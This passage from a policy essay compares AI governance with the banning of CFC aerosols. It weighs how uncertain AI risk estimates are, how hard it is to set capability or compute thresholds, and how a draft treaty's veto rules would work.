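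Ozone science was also less settled than Grey and Segerie's emphasis on consensus suggests. When the United States banned CFC sprays, nobody had yet observed ozone loss, which helps the case for acting early on AI. But chemists agreed on how chlorine destroys ozone, and they could improve their estimates in the laboratory.

Estimates of the danger from AI are mostly personal judgments. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. No laboratory measurement could settle whether 10 per cent is right. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, that no event like Hiroshima has united opinion about AI.

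The FDA could justify its ban by how little people would lose without CFC sprays. Supporters of an AI treaty can't make that argument for giving up general AI. They argue instead that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the figure, but a decision based on it depends much more on disputed science than the aerosol bans did.

The comment on *What AI governance can learn from climate* suggests legally binding thresholds for AI ability, like the Protocol's measurable limits on CFCs, but concedes that such thresholds have been hard to set. Computation is easier to count but a poor measure of danger. A tonne of CFC-12 released in 1995 did about as much damage as one released in 1985, whereas the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. The draft agreement would therefore let its technical body change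 the limits as methods improve. But the United States and China could each veto any lasting change, including a reduction needed because better methods had made the old limit unsafe.
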